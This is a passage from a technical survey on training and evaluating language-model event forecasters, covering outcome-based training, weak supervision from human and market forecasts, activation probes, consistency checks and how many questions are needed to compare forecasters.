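Matching a good human forecast therefore takes many more outcomes than matching a poor forecast. A Brier score is the unavoidable noise in the outcomes plus the forecaster's squared error, meaning the squared distance from the best available probability. In Halawi and colleagues' results, Llama-2-13B scored 0.077 worse than the crowd, so its labels had a squared error of at least 0.077. The noise in a single outcome on these questions was at most 0.149, the crowd's score, so the average of two comparable outcomes would have been at least as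 good an estimate as the model's label. If the crowd's squared error was 0.01, matching its forecast would have taken about 14 outcomes.

This argument depends mainly on the outcomes being comparable. If a model hedges too much on every question, every outcome in the training set helps correct that one habit. With 5,000 outcomes, the random error in the correction shrinks to about 0.6 of a percentage point. But if the model has to learn something different about each of 500 kinds of event, from coups to drug approvals, it has ten outcomes for each kind, and the random error is about 14 points. A human forecaster with a bias of 5 points would be a much better teacher about coups. Outcome training should therefore be good at correcting general habits, such as overconfidence, and much slower at teaching a model about particular subjects.

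*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* directly tests the effect of this noise. It takes school maths problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75 and treats each answer as a probability. One copy of a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, earned rewards for getting close to the answer. A second copy earned rewards for getting close to either 0 or 100, chosen by flipping a coin weighted by that probability, to imitate the outcome of a real event. A third copy earned rewards only for writing its answer in the right format. The researcher ran the experiment twice with different coin flips. In one run the second copy ended up closer to the copy trained on the answers, and in the other it ended up closer to the copy trained only on format. With a limited number of questions, luck in the outcomes can decide whether training works.

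Researchers can also train on a mix of outcomes and weak forecasts. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes training GPT-4o on company takeovers with targets that combine the outcome with the probability implied by market prices. The market probability has a weight of 30% when a deal is announced, and this falls to zero as the deal nears its end. In the example above, a target that is 70% outcome and 30% weak forecast has about half the variance of the outcome (0.49 × 0.21 = 0.103) and a bias of only 3 points. The market price in these targets comes from seven days after the forecast date. This does little harm when the target already includes the outcome, but if the price were used alone as a weak label, it would give the student information from a week of later news.

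*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using market forecasts together with outcomes, arguing that a model trained only on market forecasts will have difficulty surpassing the market. This is sensible advice for building a good forecaster. In a test of weak supervision, however, researchers are trying to measure how hard it is to surpass the supervisor, and mixing outcomes into the labels would hide that difficulty.

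### Learning from forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment that used human forecasts in training. They had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write 16 forecasts, with reasoning, for each question and forecast date, and kept only those with a better Brier score than the crowd's. Because training on these alone could make the model overconfident, they also dropped forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. This left 13,253 of the 73,632 forecasts, and they averaged each one with the crowd's to get a training target. If the crowd gave 60% and the event happened, they kept only forecasts between 60% and 75%, and a forecast of 70% became a target of 65%. They then fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent examples.

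The selection step causes the overconfidence. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a 70% chance and the model's forecasts fall 10 points above or below that, equally often. The 80% forecasts beat the crowd if the event happens, and the 60% forecasts beat it if the event doesn't. The average selected forecast is therefore 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%, although 70% was right. Averaging with the crowd lowers this to 72%, which is still too high.

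The full system combined three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from a model that had not been fine-tuned. Its Brier score on the later test questions was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. Without the fine-tuned model the score was 0.186, so fine-tuning improved it by 0.007. With fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, in place of fine-tuned GPT-4, the score was still about 0.182. Hidden ability in GPT-4 therefore explains little of the improvement. Fine-tuning may mostly have taught a useful way to reason through a question, which the weaker model could learn nearly as well.

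The outcomes decided which forecasts entered the training set, so this was not weak supervision. However, a weighted average that counted the crowd's forecasts four times as heavily as the system's scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone. This suggests that a less accurate forecaster can have information that people lack.

### What averaging achieves without training

A student that learns from several supervisors will tend toward their average, which is often better than any one of them. In the largest measurement of this for AI forecasters, Peng and colleagues found that across 1,121 pairs of weaker models, a plain average of the two models' forecasts beat both models 66% of the time. A student trained on an even mix of two such models' forecasts could therefore beat both in most cases without having better judgment.

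The comparison with stronger models is harder to interpret, because the fitted weights that let a weaker pair match or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups did not have to add up to 1. In one group made up mostly of models from 2024, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large with 0.23. This pair scored 0.152, against 0.180 for the strongest single model in the group. With these weights, if both models forecast 60%, the combination gives 41%. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from correcting a tendency to forecast yes too often, which can be learned from outcomes but not from weak labels. In several groups of newer models, the weights added up to about 1, so this correction was no longer necessary.

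The best individually recalibrated model matched the strongest single model in 7 of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so pairs benefit from the differences between their members. Larger groups added little: successful combinations appeared in 11 of the 16 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five. Using more than three small models as supervisors probably helps little, unless the models make very different mistakes.

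### Training on outcomes

Experiments that train on outcomes show how much a model can improve when its labels contain no human opinion. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* describes the one with the most useful control. The researchers took 9,800 Polymarket questions that resolved between July and mid-December 2024 and had two 14-billion-parameter models write two forecasts per question. They dropped the questions on which a model kept giving the same forecast, which left 9,427. They then trained each model to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome, and trained control models on randomly ranked forecasts.

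Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions that an AI had written from news articles. They tested it on 293 Metaculus questions and 500 more AI-written questions. They compared it with the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model, rather than with a shuffled-label control. The table gives the Brier scores from both projects.

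| Model and test | Untrained | Control | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 2,300 Polymarket questions | 0.221 | 0.214 (random ranking) | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, same questions | 0.212 | 0.212 (random ranking) | 0.197 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.239 (median of seven) | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 AI-written questions | 0.243 | 0.248 (median of seven) | 0.198 |

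Phi-4 improved by 0.007 even when trained on random rankings, a third of its total gain. This control kept the researchers from attributing that third to better forecasting. They suggest that Phi-4 instead learned about recent events from the news articles in its training examples, because its training cutoff was much earlier than DeepSeek's.

Like dividing by the standard deviation, ranking two forecasts ignores how much better one was than the other. If an event has a 70% chance, the higher forecast ranks first seven times in ten, even when both are already too high. The trained models' forecasts did become more extreme. DeepSeek's share of very accurate forecasts (Brier score below 0.05) rose from 23% to 33%, and its share of very bad ones (above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. This helped overall because the untrained model's forecasts had been too cautious.

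Much of the gain for Qwen3-32B also looks like better calibration. Before training, its stated probabilities on the Metaculus questions differed from the actual frequencies by about 22 points on average. Shifting each band of probabilities to match its frequency would improve the Brier score by at least the square of that gap, or 0.047. The untrained model would then score about 0.200, which is 70% of the way to the trained model's 0.179. The same calculation for the AI-written questions gives 66%. These figures are rough, and they overstate the benefit of recalibration because the correction uses the test questions. But they fit the argument about comparable outcomes, since a model can learn calibration from every question. A test of elicitation should include a recalibrated version of the untrained model, because a student that improves only its calibration hasn't shown any new insight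 into particular events.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on prediction market outcomes matched or surpassed much larger models such as OpenAI's o1. So even a small model may have forecasting ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out.

Yes-or-no questions give a noisy training signal, partly because bad reasoning often gets the right answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead used questions with names or places as answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. An AI wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles, and filtering reduced them to about 52,000. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters and gives an answer along with a probability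 q that the answer is right.

The usual reward for this format is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated probability of being right. A model with a chance c of being right does best by stating q = c, which earns c² on average. A guess with a 10% chance therefore earns only 0.01 on average, and a model trained this way answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Chandak and colleagues added 1 to the reward for right answers, which raised the average for the same guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

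Leaked answers also do damage during training. More than 40% of the questions contained their own answer at one stage of the process, even though the instructions forbade it. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. With the leaks removed, training improved the model's forecasting, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

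On 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers added 2,000 of those to the training set. A weak-supervision test should therefore train and test on the same question format. Yes-or-no questions are the practical choice because nearly all existing human forecasts answer such questions.

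Thinking Machines and Mantic trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen before a given date. Research agents gathered information on each question in advance. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each a weight, and the weighted scenarios together determined the probability. On questions from a Metaculus tournament for bots, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0 on this scale and a perfect forecast scores 100. The increase means that the typical probability the model gave to what happened rose from 65% to 69%. Without the research and scenario tools, the model gained 3 points instead of 7. How much training helps may therefore depend on the information the model has, which is one more reason to give every forecaster in the test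 the same articles.

### Learning what happened instead of how to judge

Training on outcomes also teaches a model what happened, so the test should start only after the last training outcome. None of the four projects compared in the table fully meets this condition. For three of them, the table lists a test question's forecast date as the last day from which the model could see articles or other information.

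| Project | Last training outcomes | Earliest test forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* | 15 December 2024 | About 11 December 2024 |
| Turtel and colleagues | Up to several weeks after 30 January 2025 | 1 February 2025 |
| Chandak and colleagues | April 2025 | About a month before the first questions resolved in May 2025 |
| Thinking Machines and Mantic | December 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 |

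The tiny overlap in the first project comes from placing each forecast date 14 days before resolution, a practice Halawi and colleagues warned against. The models saw both the current date and the question's closing date, so an unusually long gap between them could have revealed that the question had resolved yes early. A model trained on outcomes could have learned to use that clue, but the randomly ranked control could not.

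In the Thinking Machines project, the training questions run through the test period and months beyond it. The test questions were new to the model, but it could have learned a lot about the circumstances in which they resolved from outcomes later in 2025. The frontier models in the comparison all had training cutoffs before the tournament began, so they lacked this advantage. The 7-point gain might still be mostly skill, but we can't tell from the published results.

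Some evidence suggests that outcome training also improves judgment. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on tests of general facts and graduate-level science, where recent news doesn't help. Chandak and colleagues also found no notable difference between training on questions in date order and in random order. If the model had been picking up many facts about later events, random order should have given it an advantage on earlier questions during training, and the final result would probably have been different.

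A better check would be to group the test questions by how long after the last training outcome they were asked. Knowledge of particular events goes out of date, while better judgment should last. If the trained model's lead over the untrained one is 0.04 in the first month after training and 0.01 in the fourth, most of the first month's lead probably came from knowledge of recent events. Researchers could also train on some subjects, such as elections and economics, and test on others, such as medicine. The shuffled-label control is less useful here because it measures what the model learns from the articles but not from the outcomes.

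Live training doesn't solve this problem either, though it does prevent searches from revealing answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents forecast events that haven't happened yet. The system stores each forecast with its reasoning, adds rewards when the events resolve, and then trains the agents. Three open-source agents became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. But each round also taught them what had happened, so researchers would need to test them on events after the final round.

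The outcome-trained model's knowledge of events also lowers the student's PGR. If that knowledge accounted for half of the model's lead over the supervisor, a student that used all the available judgment would recover only half the gap.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have trained a strong model on human forecasts and then compared its accuracy on later events with that of the same forecasters. Existing studies come close in several ways.

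| Work | Labels | Scored against | Why it doesn't answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* | Market prices | Market prices | A perfect copy of the market would get the best score |
| Halawi and colleagues | Model forecasts that beat the crowd, averaged with the crowd's | Later outcomes, with the crowd for comparison | Outcomes selected the labels |
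| Peng and colleagues | Weights fitted to outcomes, with no model training | Outcomes | No student and no human labels |
| Turtel and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues, Thinking Machines | Outcomes | Later outcomes | No weak supervisor |

The work on market prices needs the least change to serve as this test. It used the 512 unresolved yes-or-no questions on Polymarket with the most money at stake. Small models were given a short summary of current information about each question and rewarded according to how close their forecasts came to the market price. After training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The outcomes could not leak into training because nobody knew them yet.

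But a human simulator would also be expected to match the market. The summaries came from an AI system with access to the live web, and articles about heavily traded questions often mention the odds, so the model may partly have learned to find the price and repeat it. The thesis treats market prices as the best available estimate of true probabilities. That makes it reasonable to score against them, but a student scored this way cannot do better than its teachers.

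To turn this into a weak-supervision test, researchers could train a much stronger model on the same kind of labels, with prices and betting odds removed from the summaries. They would then record its forecasts on a new set of open questions, alongside the market price and the forecasts of the same model without this training. The labels are free to collect, and the main drawback is the wait for the questions to resolve.

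## Reading forecasts from a model's internal activations and checking their consistency

Every model compared so far gives its forecast as a written probability. That number may be less accurate than the model's information allows, either because the model learned to imitate people in training or because it is bad at quantifying its uncertainty. Researchers can look for a better forecast in the model's internal activations, and they can check whether its written forecasts contradict one another. Both methods give results on the day of the forecast, so researchers may be tempted to use them in place of outcomes.

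### Fitting a probe and testing it on later events

As a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on examples and leave the model unchanged.

In the earlier example of a strong model released on 1 January 2026, researchers show the model every training question that resolved by 30 June, together with the articles, and record its activations at the end of the prompt, before it writes anything. They fit a probe to predict the outcomes from these activations, using some held-back training questions to choose the layer. They then freeze the probe and apply it to questions with forecast dates from 1 August onwards. For each of these questions, they collect probabilities from the probe, the model's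 stated forecast and human forecasters, and score all three once the question resolves.

A probe fitted on outcomes is a small-scale version of the model trained on outcomes, so its success would show only that the activations contain information worth eliciting. Reading forecasts from the activations without fitting to outcomes is a harder test.

| Probe fitted on | What success on later events would show |
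|---|---|
| Outcomes of earlier questions | The activations contain a usable forecast |
| Human or small-model forecasts | Weak labels are enough to find that forecast |
| Settled facts, such as who won a past election | The model represents undecided events in the same way as known facts |
| No labels at all | The forecast can be found from logical consistency alone |

### The published evidence

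Only one published study appears to have fitted probes to a forecasting model and tested them on later events. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026) used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. Their questions came from a set built by Chandak and colleagues, in which the model gives a short answer and the probability that it is right. They trained the probes to predict whether the model's answer would be right. The main test used ten answers to each of 302 questions from May to August 2025, after Qwen3-8B's release.

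The model's stated probabilities were too high. Answers it called 93% likely were right 70% of the time, and answers it called 75% likely were right 44% of the time. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 9.3 percentage points on average, while the probe's differed by 4.4. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both methods gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time.

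The probe's whole advantage was therefore calibration, which researchers can also improve by fitting a curve to the model's stated probabilities on earlier questions. A maths experiment in the same study compared the two methods on a model trained to state well-calibrated confidence. The average error was 12.5 points with the fitted curve and 14.3 with the probe. A forecasting test needs the same comparison before anyone concludes that a probe has found hidden judgment in the model.

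The results for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.7-Flash, look more promising. Probes ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% and 77% of the time, against 69% and 67% for the stated probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues then dropped the cases in which the written reasoning gave away the answer or its probability. GLM-4.5-Air's probe kept a lead of 11 points, while the lead for GLM-4.7-Flash shrank to 5.5 points and could have been chance. However, GLM-4.5-Air came out in late July 2025 and GLM-4.7-Flash months later, so their training data may have covered many of the test events, and the probes could be detecting memorized outcomes. For the model with the cleaner test, the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, though that model had also been trained to state good forecasts, which may have left less for a probe to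 add.

Probes may be more useful for checking what influenced a forecast. The researchers removed one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of them the stated probability moved by more than five points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these 107 cases. A leaked article could likewise change a forecast without noticeably changing the written reasoning.

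The study didn't train any of these probes on weak labels or compare them with human forecasters. No published work appears to have done either for events that happened after a model's training.

### Carrying over from settled facts or weak labels

A probe fitted on settled facts can rank undecided events correctly but give badly calibrated probabilities. Suppose true statements about the past sit at +1 along some direction in the activations, false ones sit at −1, and an event with a 65% chance sits at +0.3. Because the facts are easy to separate, fitting gives the probe a steep slope. With a slope of 10, the probe gives the event a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%. The ranking may still be right, so researchers should check it before they reject the probe for poor calibration. Refitting the slope on a few hundred earlier forecasting questions could then correct the probabilities.

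Weak labels avoid this problem because they are already probabilities, but the probe may learn the supervisor's beliefs. Li and Cai's result on linear students implies that a linear probe fitted by squared error does no better than its supervisor if it can reproduce all the supervisor's errors.

Some evidence suggests that human judgments are easy to predict from a model's activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from American maths competitions, each with a difficulty score based on student performance. They fitted one set of linear probes to predict that score and another to predict how often the model would solve the problem. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate.

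The gap also widened when gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer and solved more problems. The correlation for its own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40, while the one for human difficulty stayed at about 0.83. Part of the difference comes from noisier labels, since the researchers estimated the model's success rate from only five attempts per problem. Still, probes fitted on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did, so the activations held both kinds of information. Fitting a probe on human labels does not ensure that it picks out the model's own estimate.

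### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe can score well on its training questions by reading something other than the probability of the event. If the questions are about settled facts, it can read whether the model remembers the event, since events that happened got more news coverage than most events that didn't. A probe that relies on memory would answer "no" to every question about events after the training cutoff. If it gave 2% to every such question and 40% of them resolved yes, its Brier score would be 0.384, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Researchers can reduce this risk by fitting the probe only on events after the model's release, or by using false statements about events that got just as much coverage, such as a claim that the losing candidate won an election.

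A probe can also beat a constant forecast by recognising the type of question, because some types resolve yes more often than others. Suppose half the questions ask whether an official will resign, and 10% of these resolve yes. The other half ask whether a price will pass some threshold, and 60% of these resolve yes. A constant forecast of 35% has a Brier score of 0.228. A probe that reads only the question type scores 0.165 without using any information about the particular official or price. Comparing forecasts within each type removes this advantage.

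A classifier that uses only the words of the question is also a useful baseline. Lugoloobi et al. included one, and its predictions correlated with human difficulty at 0.72 to 0.74, most of the correlation the probes achieved.

The probe may also be predicting what the model is about to say. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) fitted probes to the model's activations from the question alone. On 27 classification datasets, the probes could often predict the answer the model would reach after reasoning, which saved 65% of the computation on average. They could not predict whether an answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to the model's lack of knowledge. In forecasting, a probe that only predicts the model's stated probability adds no information. Pooling the probe's forecast with the stated one, using weights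 fitted on earlier questions, shows whether the probe adds any.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the probe reads what most people expect. That belief and the best forecast agree on most questions, so the test depends on questions where the probe and the human forecasts differ widely. If the probe is more accurate than the human forecasts on those questions, it can't simply be reading the human belief, but if it is less accurate, it has found nothing better than human judgment.

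A successful probe shows what researchers can decode from a model, but not that the model uses that information, as *How Much is Left?* (2026) notes about probes in general. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) adds that a large, flexible probe can memorise quirks of its training data and learn a calculation that the model never performs. Such a probe would be a new forecaster that uses the activations as input. A linear probe is safer, and training a copy on shuffled labels shows how much of its accuracy comes from fitting alone.

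### Finding the forecast without labels

Contrast-consistent search avoids weak labels entirely. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the activations for both versions. From each version they subtract the average activations of all the versions with the same answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes" or "no". They then fit a linear probe that gives a probability p⁺ that the "yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "no" version is true. The loss for each question is

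(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 50%, and the right-hand term prevents this by rewarding confidence.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
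| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On settled questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted on correct labels. It also remained accurate when the prompt included wrongly answered questions. These lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly to 83.8%.

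The confidence term harms forecasts of undecided events. A forecast of 70% for "yes" and 30% for "no" is coherent and may be exactly right, but the term adds a penalty of 0.09. Doubling all the probe's weights reduces this penalty by turning 70% into 84%, and doubling them again gives 97%. If the event really has a 70% chance, moving the forecast from 70% to 97% raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%. The researchers list uncalibrated probabilities and questions without clear-cut answers as problems for future work.

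Subtracting the averages also distorts the forecasts if the activations represent an event's probability linearly. The average event moves to 50%, even on a set of questions where the average chance is 20%. This did little harm in the original experiments because they used equal numbers of each answer.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes". The 2022 experiments used whichever direction was more accurate. A weak supervisor could make that choice, because human forecasts would only need to be slightly better than chance overall to identify the "yes" end.

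The simplest fix is to keep the direction the method finds and refit the scale. A slope and a shift, fitted on earlier resolved questions, would correct the overconfidence and the average forecast. They can't add information about individual events, because they leave the order of the forecasts unchanged. Fitting them to human forecasts instead would not require outcomes, but it would copy any general overconfidence in those forecasts.

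Another repair replaces the confidence term with a small penalty for moving away from the weak forecast. If people say 60%, the loss for a coherent 70% would then be 0.01 instead of 0.09, and the loss would no longer push the probe toward 100%. The penalty also pulls the probe toward human errors, so the result would depend on the penalty's weight, which researchers would have to set in advance. No published study appears to have tried either repair on undecided events.

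Both repairs assume that the method has found the right direction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the method may instead find another prominent feature. "Most people expect this" is one such feature, since it flips when the statement is negated, just as truth does.

### Unsupervised elicitation where people do worse than the model

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes the self-labelling method mentioned earlier, which its developers call internal coherence maximization. The method searches for a set of labels with a high value of

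α × Σ log P(label | question, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where P is the probability that the model itself gives to a label and α is a fixed weight. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that they all follow one concept. The search starts from eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and occasionally accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then prompt or fine-tune the model with the result. On checking maths answers this gave 77.0% accuracy, against 67.0% for contrast-consistent search, and on a test of truthfulness 90.9% against 63.0%.

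One of the tasks was chosen because models are much better at it than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model has to pick the man's. Human annotators were right on 60% of test examples. The method was right on about 80%, the same as training on correct answers, and prompting with the human labels did worse. A forecasting test is meant to detect this kind of result, but the human labels used as examples were only 53.8% accurate, so these supervisors were barely better than chance.

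The blog collection dates from 2006, and the researchers couldn't inspect the training text of the Llama models they used. They consider contamination unlikely, but only new examples, such as those drawn from future events, could rule it out.

The method may transfer badly to forecasting because it assigns definite labels, so an event that the model gives a 70% probability becomes a "yes". A student trained on many such labels learns to forecast 100%, with an expected Brier score of 0.30 instead of the 0.21 it would get by forecasting 70%. Training on the model's probability for each label would avoid this.

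The other reason is that the method finds only concepts that are already natural to the model for the task. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. For an election, the model was trained on a lot of text about what people expect, and those expectations form a coherent concept that the method could find instead of the outcome. The blog task doesn't have this problem because people don't publish guesses about the sex of obscure bloggers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats methods of this type as a search for the behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability, and calls the pipeline semi-supervised. On this view the supervision comes from the original training text, most of which people wrote.

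### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Consistency checks need only the written forecasts. If a forecaster gives the Democratic and Republican candidates a 60% chance each of winning the same election, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit that such a trader could guarantee. The same ten-point error gives a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation, which should add up to 100%, give a profit of 0.010, while 89% and 1% give 0.057. A forecaster fails a check if the profit is 0.01 or more.

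"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" introduces ten checks of whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. One requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. The paper tests eight language models, with and without written reasoning, on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. Even o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check, which requires the chances that an event will and won't happen to add up to 100%, on more than half of the question pairs.

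More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. For the check on A and B, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The negation check was a much less reliable predictor, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the relationship reflects general ability, because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The researchers also tested only a small set of models.

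They then tried to improve accuracy by enforcing consistency. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until no trader could profit from inconsistencies among them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but accuracy and consistency on the other checks did not reliably improve. A forecaster that always gives 50% passes seven of the ten checks.

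*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%, which is impossible. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this adjustment makes the first forecast worse and the second better, and the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025. The total can never rise, because true probabilities are consistent and moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent point never takes it further from them. But the adjustment can only reduce error that makes the forecasts inconsistent, so it would leave forecasts of 90% and 80% unchanged even though both are far too high.

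The same study reports a much larger improvement from a method that started with forecasts and reasoning from GPT-5.1 with web search. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about six related ones, such as its negation or a version with a higher threshold. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read the forecasts and reasoning for the whole group and produced new probabilities. Its training combined the Brier score on real outcomes, a penalty for inconsistency and a penalty for moving far from the original forecast. The test used 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, after Qwen3.6-35B's release.

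The Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. The table gives changes from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
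| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Accuracy improved just as much without the inconsistency penalty, so the gain seems to come from training on outcomes and reading the reasoning. GPT-5.1 eliminated every contradiction when told to, but became less accurate. A student that passes more consistency checks after weak supervision may therefore be no better at forecasting.

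### Coherent forecasts can be wrong

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June, a 5% chance of a cut of at least half a point, and an 80% chance of no cut. Another gives 70%, 25% and 30%. Both sets are consistent, as is any set derived from a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes, even one that fits the world badly. Consistency checks therefore can't show which forecaster is more accurate. If the true chance of a cut is 70%, the expected Brier score on that question is 0.46 for the first forecaster and 0.21 for the second, but detecting the difference requires the outcomes of many such questions.

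Consistency checks can still reveal problems long before the events take place. Paleka and his co-authors also released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. But a model that passes them all could be either of the two forecasters above.

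## Scoring the forecasts and deciding how many questions are needed

Outcomes are the only way to tell which of two coherent forecasters is more accurate, but one outcome is weak evidence. Suppose people give an event a 60% chance, the student gives it 70%, and it happens. The student gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.16, but the likelihood ratio is only 7 to 6 in its favor. If the event doesn't happen, the student scores 0.49 and the people 0.36, and the likelihood ratio is 4 to 3 in the people's favor. Both forecasts remain plausible either way, so researchers should work out how many questions they need before they start.

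### The sample-size calculation

Assume that the student reports the true probability p and that people report p + δ. On one question, the student's gain over the people is

(p + δ − o)² − (p − o)² = δ² + 2δ(p − o)

where o is the outcome, 1 or 0. On average o equals p, so the last term averages out to zero and the expected gain is δ². The last term is luck, and its standard deviation is 2δ√(p(1 − p)). If p is 70% and people are off by 10 points, the expected gain is 0.010 and the standard deviation is 0.092, about nine times as large.

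Averaging over n independent questions leaves the expected gain unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √n. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. The expected gain then has to be 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average, which gives

n ≈ 2.8² × 4p(1 − p) / δ² ≈ 31.4 p(1 − p) / δ²

For events with a true probability of 70%, the numbers are:

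| People's error | Expected Brier gain | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 165 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 660 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,640 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 16,500 |

These figures assume a perfect student. Suppose the true chance is 70%, people forecast 60% and the student forecasts 75%. The student is still the better forecaster, but its expected gain falls to 0.1² − 0.05² = 0.0075. The two forecasts are now 15 points apart, so chance has a larger effect on the difference between their scores. Detecting the gain takes about 2,640 questions, four times as many as for a student that forecasts 70%.

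Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the same formula for how much luck affects a comparison between an AI agent's forecasts and Polymarket prices. They estimate that detecting a lead of 0.02 takes about 350 questions when the two forecasts differ by 15 percentage points, or about 440 if the test must also be able to detect that the agent is worse. They also simulated several agents on 350 questions. Three agents that had more information than the simulated market beat it by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of these leads was distinguishable from chance.

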